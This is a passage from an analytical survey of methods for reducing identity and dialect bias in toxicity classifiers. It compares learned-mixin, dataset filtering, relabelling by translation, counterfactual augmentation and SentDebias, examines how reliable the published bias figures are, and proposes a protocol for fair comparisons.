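Because of these small gains, Zhou and colleagues left adversarial training out of *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* and tested other methods on the Founta dataset. They also left out reweighting, which *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) applies to the same problem. Learned-mixin trains the main model alongside a deliberately biased one, whose only input here was the tweet's estimated dialect. The filtering methods kept a third of the training tweets, so their control is a random third. The last row of the table is a relabelling experiment.

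| Training | Correlation of AAE and toxic labels in the training data | F1 | FPR on AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 0.408 | 92.33 | 16.84% |
| Learned-mixin, all tweets | 0.408 | 92.26 | 16.07% |
| Random third | 0.403 | 92.18 | 16.67% |
| AFLite | 0.358 | 91.94 | 16.84% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 0.297 | 92.45 | 15.99% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 0.288 | 92.61 | 13.71% |
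| DataMaps, easy tweets | 0.535 | 91.94 | 19.46% |
| Relabelled, all tweets | 0.345 | 91.64 | 12.69% |

Learned-mixin lowered the FPR by less than a point, even though its biased model used the dialect estimates directly. AFLite weakened the correlation in the data but did not change the FPR. Keeping only the hard tweets, those whose labels are difficult for a model to predict, worked best among the filters and did not lower F1. These tweets probably include many harmless ones that an ordinary classifier would flag as toxic, and a model needs such examples in its training data.

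### Relabelling by translation

All of those methods accept the raters' labels. Zhou and colleagues tried to correct them instead, on the assumption that a tweet in AAE and its equivalent in white-aligned English deserve the same label. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the 8,260 training tweets that the dialect model assigned to AAE and raters had labelled toxic.
2. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model, four examples of AAE sentences with translations, taken from a linguist's work, and had it translate each tweet.
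3. They ran the translations through two classifiers, one trained on the original dataset and the other on translated tweets.
4. If either classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless.
5. They trained a new classifier on all the tweets with the corrected labels.

This changed 954 labels, or 12% of the toxic AAE tweets. Three of the researchers then checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them. If the sample is typical, roughly 150 of the 954 tweets should have kept their toxic label.

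The procedure is circular because the classifiers used to find wrong labels were trained on those same labels. They can correct a wrong toxic label only if they don't flag the text's translation into white-aligned English. If raters also mislabelled a harmless phrase in white-aligned English, the classifiers will flag the translation and the error will stay.

Translation also changes more than dialect. In one example, GPT-3 turned "yo ass" into "you", and in another it replaced the n-word with "guy". The classifier then received a sentence without the word that had probably led raters to call the tweet toxic. When the translation of a mild complaint kept its swear word, the label stayed toxic. The method may therefore work largely by finding tweets that are offensive only because of one word that GPT-3 happened to remove. That is sensible for "yo ass", but the method would treat a translation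 that softens a real insult the same way.

The evaluation has a similar problem, because the dialect model that determined which tweets were eligible for relabelling also defines the AAE tweets in the test. Changing toxic labels to harmless ones for a group of training tweets should make a classifier flag similar test tweets less often, whether or not the new labels are correct. A control that relabelled 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE tweets would have shown how much of the improvement depends on choosing the right ones.

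Zhou and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and strongly warn against using the method in real applications. GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE, and language models sometimes produce toxic text, which could make some translations more toxic than the originals. The researchers recommend having people write the translations and using raters who speak AAE or have studied it.

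### Sorting by the author's race

The methods rank differently in a test that doesn't rely on estimated dialect. Zhou and colleagues sampled 12,000 tweets from a collection written by survey participants who had reported their own race, and compared how often each classifier flagged tweets by Black and white authors.

| Training | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio | Gap, points |
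|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all tweets | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 | 5.37 |
| Learned-mixin, all tweets | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 | 5.06 |
| Random third | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 | 4.96 |
| AFLite | 11.64% | 7.32% | 1.59 | 4.33 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 12.17% | 6.75% | 1.80 | 5.42 |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 | 5.31 |
| DataMaps, easy tweets | 16.30% | 8.46% | 1.94 | 7.83 |
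| Relabelled, all tweets | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 | 3.67 |

The filter that keeps hard tweets cut the FPR on AAE tweets by three points, but it barely changed the gap in flag rates between Black and white authors, which went from 5.37 to 5.31 points. Flag rates fell by 12% for white authors and only 7% for Black authors, so the ratio between them rose from 1.74 to 1.84. A platform that chose this filter for its result on dialect would flag fewer tweets by Black users, but those users would make up a larger share of the people it flags.

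These tweets have no toxicity labels, so the gap measures over-flagging only if Black and white authors write toxic tweets equally often, which Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume. Sap and colleagues make a similar assumption about dialects and say that testing it would take a deep understanding of each community's norms for profanity. If the true rates differ, the ideal gap is not zero. The gap can also shrink because a classifier flags more tweets by white authors, as happened with the random third.

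The paper's conclusion is that relabelling works better than debiasing. On these figures relabelling does come first in both tests, and the result for authors is the stronger evidence, because the dialect model had no part in it. But the lead is small. The relabelled model's FPR on AAE tweets is one point below the best filter's, and its gap between authors is 0.66 points below AFLite's. Only 374 of the survey's 4,132 participants were African American. If the sample of tweets has the same proportions, about 1,100 of them are by Black authors, and each gap in the table has a margin of error of roughly two points. (Comparisons between methods are somewhat more precise, since all the classifiers saw the same tweets.)

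The random third, which had no debiasing, had a smaller gap than learned-mixin and both recommended versions of DataMaps, and nearly the same ratio as AFLite. Differences of half a point between methods therefore mean little. The experiment supports the conclusion that changing 954 labels did at least as much to reduce bias as any of the more elaborate methods. F1 fell by 0.7 points, but the test labels are themselves biased, so it is unknown whether the change also made the classifier miss more abuse.

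### Dialect and newer models

Older classifiers with this problem remain in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular open classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, on 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 standard English tweets. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English. The median for AAE was about 0.05, so most AAE tweets scored low and a minority with high scores raised the average. Nobody labelled the tweets for toxicity, so some of that minority may be toxic.

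Matched texts help separate the effect of dialect from the effect of content. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 short messages, each written with the same content in African American English (AAE) and standard American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the AAE versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only 20 messages, and the AAE versions use features from a linguist's inventory more regularly than real messages might. Still, a platform that labels its training data with language models instead of human raters could reproduce the raters' bias.

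Törnberg also found that reducing bias against explicit signs of identity need not reduce bias against dialect. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, but rated people who wrote in AAE as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Developers may be correcting the bias that auditors can most easily see. Other tests of language models also find dialect effects. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), GPT-4o-mini missed joy about four times as often in tweets dense with AAE. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, are about 4 percentage points less accurate on AAE texts.

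The direction of the error varies, though. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that block unsafe requests to image generators, using prompts that GPT-5.4 had translated into five dialects. One open filter penalised AAE speakers, wrongly flagging 32.4% of harmless prompts in AAE compared with 15.6% in standard English. OpenAI's moderation service flagged almost no harmless prompts in either, but it protected AAE speakers slightly less, catching 26.9% of harmful prompts in AAE compared with 30.0% in standard English. Random typos that changed the prompts' numerical representations as much as the dialect translations did had almost no effect on the first filter's false positive rate, so it wasn't reacting to unfamiliar text in general.

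Kim and colleagues also retrained the open filter. When all the training prompts were in standard English, its FPRs for the other dialects differed from its FPR for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data (about 40 prompts, by the paper's description of its dataset), the difference was 0.1 points with ordinary training. The task was unusually easy, with accuracy close to 100%, and no AAE speakers checked the translations. But every translated prompt kept the label of its original, so the labels could not depend on dialect. The Founta dataset has thousands of AAE tweets, and classifiers trained on it still over-flag them, which suggests that more AAE text will not help much unless its labels are right.

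## Comparing the methods under the same conditions

Figures from two studies may not be comparable even when both use the same attribute. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and Avci both trained on Wikipedia comments, tested on template sentences and added up the differences in false positive rate (FPR) across identity terms. In Zhang and colleagues' study, weighting reduced the total from 7.41 for the ordinary classifier to 4.80. Liu and Avci's ordinary classifier had a total of 2.77 with no debiasing, so comparing totals across the two studies would wrongly suggest that weighting is worse than no debiasing.

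Besides the attribute, a published result depends on the dataset, the base model, the threshold, what the researchers tuned for, how much training data each method got and how many times they trained it. Any of these can change the result by more than the debiasing does.

### One method on several datasets

For their survey, Garg, Masud and colleagues reran the dialect experiments from *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* with the original settings and added two smaller datasets. Learned-mixin lowered the false positive rate on Black-aligned tweets from 11.5% to 7.5% in the Founta dataset. It raised the rate from 0.9% to 30.8% in the Davidson dataset and left it at 2.4% in the third dataset, of racist and sexist tweets.

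On the Davidson tweets, the FPR also rose for white-aligned tweets, from 3.2% to 19.3%, so the classifier got worse for both groups as well as more biased. Garg, Masud and colleagues suspect that the dataset was too small and had other biases. But when Zhou and colleagues tried learned-mixin on the Davidson tweets, the FPR on African American English (AAE) fell slightly, from 24.76% to 22.86%. The two teams probably used different labels. Zhou and colleagues counted 83% of the tweets as toxic, while the survey's ordinary classifier seems to have flagged only 6.3% of white-aligned tweets and 1.5% of Black-aligned ones. The survey may have counted only tweets labeled "hate speech" as toxic, and not those labeled offensive.

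The survey's results on the Founta dataset have a different problem.

| Training | FPR, Black-aligned tweets | FPR, white-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.5% | 4.0% |
| Random subset | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| AFLite | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| DataMaps, easy tweets | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| Learned-mixin | 7.5% | 2.75% |

In the survey's table, the random subset and AFLite have identical results on all four figures, to three decimal places. Two classifiers trained on different tweets would almost never agree so closely. Somebody may have copied a row by mistake or loaded the same file for both runs, in which case the table contains no result for AFLite. If the figures are genuine, AFLite did no better than discarding tweets at random.

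The random subset is also a problem for the other methods, because it halved the FPR with no debiasing and beat learned-mixin. In the original experiments, a random third of the data left the FPR on AAE tweets almost unchanged, and the easy tweets, which did best in the survey, gave the worst result. The ranking reversed on the same dataset with supposedly identical settings. The survey gives no spread across repeated runs, so chance could explain some of the difference.

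### One method on several base models

Garg, Masud and colleagues also reran an experiment on gender bias with three kinds of neural network. To reduce the bias, they combined word vectors stripped of gender associations, training texts with the gendered words swapped, and a first round of training on the Founta tweets. With ordinary word vectors and no debiasing, all three networks missed between 20% and 25% of the toxic tweets in the dataset of racist and sexist tweets. With all three measures, one network still missed 25%, but another missed 71% and the third 91%.

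How well a correction applied after training works can also depend on the model. Jin and colleagues measured how far each group's name raised or lowered a classifier's score on template sentences, then subtracted that amount from its scores on other texts about the group. This helped Perspective API, which had been scoring texts about women too low. Its recall, the share of hateful texts it catches, rose from 62% to 78% for women, and its average F1 across seven groups rose from 0.84 to 0.88. For the classifier released by Zhou and colleagues, average F1 stayed at 0.61. Nearly all of that classifier's scores were close to 0 or 1, so a moderate shift rarely moved a text across the threshold.

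The threshold and the tuning target can matter just as much, as in the earlier twelve-comment example and the model selection experiment by Idrissi and colleagues. A fair comparison therefore has to hold these conditions fixed and change only the method. Two studies come fairly close to doing this.

### Eight classifiers trained on the same tweets

In 2021 Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one language model, RoBERTa-large, on the Founta tweets in eight ways and tested every version on the same 12,893 tweets. Of these, 602 contained a neutral mention of a minority, such as "gay" or "Muslim". The second and fourth columns below contain published figures, and the other two contain estimates.

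| Training | FPR, neutral identity mentions | Harmless tweets flagged, of about 293 | F1, all tweets | Estimated FNR, neutral identity mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.24% | 30 | 92.33 | 11% |
| Random third | 9.33% | 27 | 92.18 | 12% |
| Learned-mixin, swear words | 13.99% | 41 | 85.59 | 13% |
| Learned-mixin, swear words and identity terms | 11.15% | 33 | 86.94 | 17% |
| AFLite | 11.26% | 33 | 91.94 | 9% |
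| DataMaps, ambiguous tweets | 7.39% | 22 | 92.45 | 14% |
| DataMaps, hard tweets | 6.26% | 18 | 92.61 | 14% |
| DataMaps, easy tweets | 5.92% | 17 | 91.94 | 19% |

The paper doesn't give the number of harmless tweets, but the rates reveal it. All eight fit 293 harmless tweets and three training runs. For example, 10.24% is 90 flags out of 3 × 293 = 879. That leaves 309 toxic tweets. The published F1 on these 602 tweets then gives the false negative rate (FNR), because

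F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed).

The ordinary classifier had an F1 of 89.76 and wrongly flagged 30 tweets, so it must have caught about 276 toxic tweets and missed about 33.

The classifier trained on the easy subset had the lowest FPR. This is odd, because identity mentions correlated more strongly with toxicity in that subset (0.077) than in the original data (0.045). But the advantage looks negligible given the estimated FNR, since this classifier flagged one fewer harmless tweet than the one trained on the hard subset and missed about 15 more toxic ones. Zhou and colleagues also noted its lower F1 and called it less competent than the baseline.

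The hard subset is a better candidate, since it gave the highest F1 overall. Compared with the ordinarily trained classifier, the one trained on this subset wrongly flagged about 12 fewer tweets that mention a minority, but it missed about 11 additional toxic ones. The proper baseline is the classifier trained on the random third, because it saw the same amount of data. Against that baseline, the improvement in FPR is 3.1 points instead of 4.0.

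Learned-mixin's biased model counted swear words, and the method cut the FPR on tweets containing them from 64.72% to about 44%, but F1 also fell by five to seven points. It also did better than the other methods on 3,000 sentences that people had written so that the toxic ones contained almost no swearing. The filtering methods did not beat the baselines there. Learned-mixin would have ranked first on the swear-word test alone, but both versions of it flagged more harmless identity mentions than ordinary training did.

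Jin and colleagues later tested Zhou and colleagues' released classifier, which was trained on tweets with corrected dialect labels. When a template sentence named Black people, the classifier's score was 34 points out of 100 above the median for seven groups, the largest bias of any model in the test. It also caught 96% of hateful texts about Black people but only 25% of those about women. The test included no ordinary classifier trained on the same tweets, and the other models had learned from different data, so these results don't show whether relabelling increased or reduced the bias. Relabelling was meant to correct dialect bias, and it may have left the identity bias of the Founta tweets unchanged.

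### When one tweet changes the result

For possibly offensive mentions of minorities, the second version of learned-mixin lowered the FPR from the ordinary classifier's 85.71% to 71.43%. This 14-point fall, which looks like the largest improvement for any kind of identity mention, may reflect a difference of only two tweets. If the category has only about 14 harmless tweets, the rates are 12/14 and 10/14.

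The count of 14 harmless tweets is an inference, but several figures support it. The random third and the easy subset both have a rate of 83.33% with a standard deviation of 3.4, which is what three runs with 12, 12 and 11 flags out of 14 would give. With 14 tweets, each one moves the rate by 7.1 points in a single run, or 2.4 points in the average of three runs. The F1 scores also fit this count, and they suggest that the version of learned-mixin that cleared two more harmless tweets missed about 15 of the 539 toxic ones, while the ordinary classifier missed almost none. A program that flagged every tweet in the category would have an F1 of 98.7, about the same as the 98.8 for ordinary training.

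The Davidson dataset leaves even fewer harmless tweets. Zhou and colleagues report that learned-mixin raised the FPR there from 25.00% to 28.57% for neutral mentions and from 63.64% to 72.73% for swear words, and lowered it from 57.14% to 42.86% for possibly offensive mentions. The smallest counts that fit these rates are 28, 11 and 7 harmless tweets, respectively. If those are the actual counts, each change is a single tweet. The small improvement on AAE in the same dataset is consistent with the number of wrongly flagged tweets falling from 26 to 24 out of 105.

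The results for neutral mentions are more reliable. With 293 harmless tweets, an FPR of 10% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way. Comparisons between methods are more precise because every classifier was tested on the same tweets. The drop from 30 wrongly flagged tweets to 18 is therefore probably real, but a difference of one or two tweets is too small to rank the methods.

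### Six training methods and three prompts

In 2025, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, which covered race (Black and white), gender (female and male) and religion (Christian, Muslim and Jewish). They trained every version of BERT on the same number of comments from the Civil Comments dataset. The test set had 2,000 comments for each racial group and each gender, and 1,000 for each religion.

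Two of the six training methods are new here. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to rely on any one association. Causal debias is meant to keep predictions stable when words related to the bias change. The three prompts were for Qwen3-4B. The few-shot prompt added labelled examples, the imagination prompt asked the model to imagine a world without a certain bias, such as racial bias, and the instruction prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes.

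The three tables below give the results for race, gender and religion. The FPR and FNR gaps are the sums defined earlier. When there are only two groups, each sum equals the difference between the two groups' rates. The counterfactual gap is out of 100.

| Method (race) | Accuracy (%) | FPR gap | FNR gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 78.38 | 0.50 | 10.04 | 3.17 |
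| Group balancing | 79.25 | 0.25 | 10.46 | 3.79 |
| Group-class balancing | 78.00 | 2.42 | 10.63 | 4.43 |
| CDA | 76.83 | 5.88 | 18.45 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 78.53 | 0.78 | 10.82 | 3.43 |
| Attention entropy | 79.15 | 0.99 | 11.71 | 2.95 |
| Causal debias | 78.80 | 3.90 | 7.98 | 3.83 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 69.55 | 7.13 | 13.25 | 2.55 |
| Few-shot | 70.15 | 10.02 | 11.89 | 3.18 |
| Imagination | 71.23 | 4.03 | 11.62 | 2.98 |
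| Instruction | 70.40 | 4.30 | 11.11 | 2.02 |

| Method (gender) | Accuracy (%) | FPR gap | FNR gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 88.05 | 0.03 | 11.98 | 0.66 |
| Group balancing | 87.25 | 1.73 | 5.38 | 0.42 |
| Group-class balancing | 87.02 | 0.99 | 7.26 | 0.98 |
| CDA | 86.70 | 2.00 | 7.57 | 0.50 |
| Dropout | 88.20 | 1.46 | 3.50 | 0.52 |
| Attention entropy | 87.67 | 0.10 | 7.11 | 0.67 |
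| Causal debias | 86.17 | 0.46 | 10.67 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 79.75 | 1.40 | 3.71 | 2.41 |
| Few-shot | 80.73 | 2.50 | 9.15 | 3.34 |
| Imagination | 80.40 | 2.11 | 9.21 | 3.16 |
| Instruction | 79.77 | 0.39 | 5.24 | 1.83 |

| Method (religion) | Accuracy (%) | FPR gap | FNR gap | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 85.93 | 5.77 | 30.90 | 1.27 |
| Group balancing | 86.83 | 11.53 | 30.31 | 2.01 |
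| Group-class balancing | 85.77 | 3.09 | 33.14 | 0.71 |
| CDA | 84.83 | 5.67 | 24.12 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | 85.03 | 5.93 | 27.16 | 1.51 |
| Attention entropy | 84.93 | 4.99 | 26.52 | 1.58 |
| Causal debias | 86.40 | 8.82 | 30.46 | 2.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 77.50 | 21.07 | 5.17 | 3.32 |
| Few-shot | 79.53 | 19.31 | 5.57 | 3.76 |
| Imagination | 80.83 | 10.51 | 4.28 | 2.20 |
| Instruction | 80.47 | 4.67 | 5.08 | 1.71 |

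No method improved every measure. The measures conflict most clearly for counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) on race. The counterfactual gap fell from 3.17 to 0.50, so swapping "Black" and "white" hardly changed a comment's score. But the FPR gap rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points. Given 1,000 harmless comments about each race, the ordinary classifier would wrongly flag 5 more for one race than for the other, and the CDA classifier would wrongly flag 59 more. The FNR gap also rose, from 10.04 to 18.45 points. Given 1,000 toxic comments about each race, the difference in how many the classifier missed would grow from about 100 to about 185.

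The paper doesn't report which race had the higher rates, but one race probably had the higher FPR and the other the higher FNR. If the same race had both, its accuracy would be at least 5.88 points lower than the other's, assuming that similar shares of the two groups' comments are toxic, but the accuracy gap was only 2.35 points. The classifier therefore probably flags comments about one race more readily, whether they are harmless or toxic. CDA stops the classifier from using the name of the group, but comments about Black and white people also differ in their topics and other words. In the ordinary classifier, the effect of the name may have partly cancelled out the effect of those other words.

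Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RoBERTa, with models trained on all three kinds of bias at once, and with a second dataset, for eight settings in all. In all eight, CDA narrowed the counterfactual gap for race, gender and religion but widened the FPR gap for race. It narrowed the FPR gap for religion in seven of the eight, so its effect on the FPR gap differs between race and religion.

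Most of the other differences are less reliable. For gender, all six methods widened the FPR gap and narrowed the FNR gap, but much of this apparent tradeoff may come from comparing typical results with an unusual baseline. The ordinary classifier used as the baseline had an FPR gap of 0.03, which had almost no room to fall, and an unusually large FNR gap of 11.98. On the same comments, the other three ordinary classifiers had FPR gaps of 0.58 to 1.66 and FNR gaps of 2.78 to 8.58.

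The published accuracies also correspond to whole numbers of comments out of 4,000 or 3,000, which suggests that each row describes one trained model instead of an average over several. A single run can be misleading. In the table for race, group balancing has a smaller counterfactual gap than group-class balancing (3.79 against 4.43). In the paper's later experiment on combined methods, the order is reversed, with the published changes implying gaps of 4.50 for group balancing and 3.05 for group-class balancing.

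Changing the dataset can reverse a result, even when both samples come from the same source. Causal debias was tested on Civil Comments and on the version of it released for a public competition. It narrowed the counterfactual gap for gender in all four models on Civil Comments but in none on the competition version. For religion, it narrowed the gap in one model on Civil Comments and in all four on the competition version.

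Among the prompts, the instruction looks best. It narrowed the counterfactual gap for all three language models, and it cut Qwen3-4B's FPR gap for religion from 21.07 to 4.67. However, some of this improvement may have little to do with fairness. On the second dataset, one sentence about racial stereotypes raised accuracy on comments about race from 66.75% to 78.00% for Qwen3-4B and from 54.00% to 77.00% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the comments are harmless, so increases that large must come mainly from the models flagging fewer comments of every kind. The FNR gap for religion also grew, from 5.89 to 26.74 for Qwen3-4B and from 8.33 to 36.36 for Llama-3.2-3B.

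The effect of the few-shot prompt again depended heavily on the base model. With the same kind of examples, accuracy on race in the second dataset fell from 66.75% to 57.88% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 54.00% to 73.12% for Llama-3.2-3B.

### Choosing a winner before the test

These tables show which classifier did best on the test comments, but a platform has to choose one before seeing such results, using a smaller validation set. To check whether this works, Wang and colleagues ranked every version of a model on validation comments (500 for race and gender, 200 for religion) and compared that ranking with the one on the test comments.

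For the counterfactual gap, the validation ranking of the prompts matched the test ranking exactly. For the gaps in accuracy, FPR and FNR, validation scores predicted the test ranking no better than chance, so a platform would have gained nothing by picking the classifier with the smallest FPR gap on its validation set.

The likely reason is the number of comments. Suppose a validation set has 200 harmless comments about each of two groups, and the classifier's true FPR is 10% for both. The standard deviation of the measured difference is

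√(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.03,

or 3 points. Chance alone would then produce an average gap of about 2.4 points, and five of the seven BERT classifiers in the table for race have a gap of about that size or less. To bring the standard deviation down to half a point, a researcher would need 7,200 harmless comments about each group. The counterfactual gap needs far fewer, because every comment is compared with its own swapped copy and differences in topic cancel out.

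FNR gaps are even harder to measure because toxic comments are rarer. The second dataset has only 200 test comments for each religion. In one large sample of Civil Comments, about 5% of the comments that mention Christians are toxic. If the same is true here, the FNR for Christians depends on about ten comments, and each one changes it by about ten points. That may be why the FNR gap for religion ranges from 13 to 64 points across the BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the second dataset, with no clear pattern by method.

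The methods may still differ. The effect of CDA on race appeared in eight settings, which is much better evidence than first place in one table. But if a method has the smallest FPR gap on one test set by only a point or two, that is weak evidence that it would also have the smallest gap on another set of comments.

### Debiasing the language model first

Models like BERT can pick up stereotypes before fine-tuning, so removing them first might help. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury and Katsigiannis, 2023) compared this approach with changing the training data, using BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller model, ALBERT, on Civil Comments.

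To debias the language model they used SentDebias. It collects sentences that contain identity words such as "woman" and "man", and finds the main directions *v*ₖ in which the model's representations of those sentences vary. It then subtracts those directions from the representation *h* of every sentence:

*h*′ = *h* − Σ (*h* · *v*ₖ) *v*ₖ.

If the directions capture only gender, *h*′ keeps the rest of the sentence's meaning. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tested each of the three models for gender, race and religion, and compared the groups' FPR, FNR and AUC. When the language model was debiased first, all three gaps narrowed in only one of the nine cases, RoBERTa on religion. The FPR gap grew in five cases and shrank in three. One of those three decreases is uncertain, because the paper gives BERT's original gap for gender as 0.090 in one table and 0.008 in another. If the smaller number is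 right, debiasing widened that gap too.

SentDebias did lower the models' scores on two of three stereotype tests, so it had some effect. Training on the toxic comments afterwards probably teaches the models new associations between groups and toxicity, or revives old ones that SentDebias had only hidden.

Applying SentDebias after training on toxicity produced nearly perfect fairness scores, with many gaps of exactly zero, but it left the classifiers with AUCs between 0.42 and 0.56, about as good as random scoring. Most of them flagged almost every comment or almost none. Such a classifier has equal error rates across groups because its output barely depends on the comment.

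CDA did best, narrowing all three gaps in six of the nine cases and slightly raising the overall AUC of every model. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result for race, but the tests were different. Elsafoury and Katsigiannis built their test set by swapping identity terms, as CDA does, so comments about one group also appeared with the names of the others. As with templates, a classifier that ignores the names then has nearly equal error rates across groups, so the FPR gap measures almost the same thing as the counterfactual gap. Wang and colleagues measured error rates on unaltered comments, where topics still differ between groups. Even on the swapped test set, both cases in which CDA clearly widened a gap involved race.

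The choice of test set had a larger effect than most of the debiasing. When Elsafoury and Katsigiannis tested the same ordinary RoBERTa classifier on the swapped comments instead of the original ones, its FNR gap fell from 12.7 to 1.1 points for race and rose from 3.0 to 16.0 points for religion.

The CDA models also trained on more data than the ordinary models, 382,212 comments compared with about 160,000, with the same number of passes through the data. Some of the increase in AUC may come from this extra training. Wang and colleagues used the same number of training comments for every method, so their CDA model probably saw fewer different comments, which may explain part of its lower accuracy. Both arrangements are valid, but they test different things, and a study could easily report both.

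### Combining methods with different targets

CDA targets the counterfactual gap and balancing targets error rates, so a researcher could use both. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) compared the two approaches for gender bias in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, measuring each on both statistical and causal fairness. CDA and sampling-based methods each reduced the kind of bias they were designed to reduce, but not necessarily the other kind. Combining them reduced both.

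Elsafoury and Katsigiannis also combined two methods. They added altered copies of toxic comments until about half of the comments about each group were toxic, then swapped the identity terms (CDA). For RoBERTa on race, CDA alone widened the FPR gap from 0.3 to 1.8 points and the FNR gap from 1.1 to 3.8, while the combination left the FPR gap at 0.3 and narrowed the FNR gap to 0.6. But the combination lowered overall AUC from 0.851 to 0.825, while CDA alone raised it to 0.873. Training on data that is half toxic, far above the real share, makes a model flag more comments, so this combination may be a poor choice for reducing over-flagging.

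### A minimal protocol

A comparison would avoid most of these failures if the researchers did the following:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the same data, with the same base model and the same number of training steps. Without one, nobody can tell whether the released classifier that over-flags mentions of Black people got that bias from relabelling or from the Founta tweets.
2. Add a random subset of the same size for every method that discards data. In the survey's rerun this control beat learned-mixin and matched AFLite exactly.
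3. Measure error rates on real comments and the counterfactual gap on swapped ones, and report them separately. CDA looks much better when the test for error rates also consists of swapped comments.
4. Give the FPR and FNR of every group at a stated threshold, along with the overall AUC. Gaps alone would put the classifiers that SentDebias ruined near the top.
5. Publish the number of harmless and toxic test texts in each group. Readers could then see at once that a fall from 85.71% to 71.43% may be two tweets.
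6. Train each version at least five times and report the spread. The two balancing methods changed places between experiments in the same paper.
7. Fix one rule for choosing settings, apply it to every method on validation data, and test only the models it selects. If the rule uses gaps in error rates, the validation set has to be far larger than 500 comments.
8. Repeat the comparison with a second base model and with comments from a different source. Learned-mixin helped on one set of tweets and ruined the classifier on another, and causal debias reversed its results between two samples of the same comments.

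## How a bias score can improve while the problem remains

Even a well-run comparison can rank the wrong method first, because a bias score sometimes improves for reasons that have little to do with over-flagging. For example, the test set may contain a different mix of comments, or the classifier may have become worse for everyone.

### The mix of test comments changes the score

Pinned AUC preceded the five ranking measures. To calculate it for "gay", a researcher combines comments that contain the word with an equal number drawn from the whole test set, then computes the ordinary AUC of the combined set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tried it on the first and sixth versions of Perspective API's classifier in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*. Jigsaw had debiased the sixth version by adding harmless training texts with identity terms.

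The test set had 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, and 1,514 contained "gay". The researchers deleted half of the harmless sentences with "gay", which left 1,136, about two thirds of them toxic. The first version's pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, averaged over 100 random deletions, although the classifier hadn't changed. The sixth version's pinned AUC rose from 0.96 to 0.97.

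AUC counts pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment, and the pool contains four kinds of pair. Pinned AUC is therefore a weighted average of four AUCs:

pinned AUC = *w*₁ × background AUC + *w*₂ × subgroup AUC + *w*₃ × BNSP AUC + *w*₄ × BPSN AUC,

where each weight is that kind's share of all the pairs. The table applies this to the first version. Its last three AUCs are published, and the background AUC of 0.94 is an estimate that reproduces both pinned AUCs.

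| Pairs compared | AUC | Weight before deletion | Weight after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic background, harmless background | 0.94 | 25% | 26% |
| Toxic "gay", harmless "gay" | 0.98 | 25% | 23% |
| Toxic "gay", harmless background (BNSP) | 1.00 | 25% | 34% |
| Toxic background, harmless "gay" (BPSN) | 0.57 | 25% | 17% |
| Pinned AUC | | 0.87 | 0.91 |

None of the four AUCs changed. The deletion only gave less weight to the pairs that reveal over-flagging, because it left fewer harmless sentences with "gay" to form them.

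Pinned AUC is distorted more on real comments. At the toxicity rates in Civil Comments, the pairs that reveal over-flagging of comments about homosexuality get about 10% of the weight, and the pairs that reveal missed abuse get 44%. Pinned AUC is therefore least sensitive to over-flagging for groups with the highest share of toxic comments about them, which are also the groups a classifier is most likely to over-flag. Borkan and colleagues recommend reporting the separate AUCs instead.

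A bias score also depends on the kinds of sentence in the test, whichever measure a researcher uses. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged used reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. Among sentences with the same wording, the differences in false positive rate between groups shrank toward zero, while the differences in false negative rate remained.

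Flagging a reclaimed slur is still a mistake, and it harms people who use the word about themselves. The 10.4% figure therefore reflects a real harm, but it is a poor measure of how GLM handles mentions of Black people in general. A researcher could also remove most of the gap by leaving reclaimed slurs out of the test. Publishing the errors for each type of sentence would prevent both misreadings and reveal mistakes that a gap between groups can't show. For example, MiniMax, another model in the same study, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, at about the same rate for every group.

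### Better ranking, but scores that are still too high

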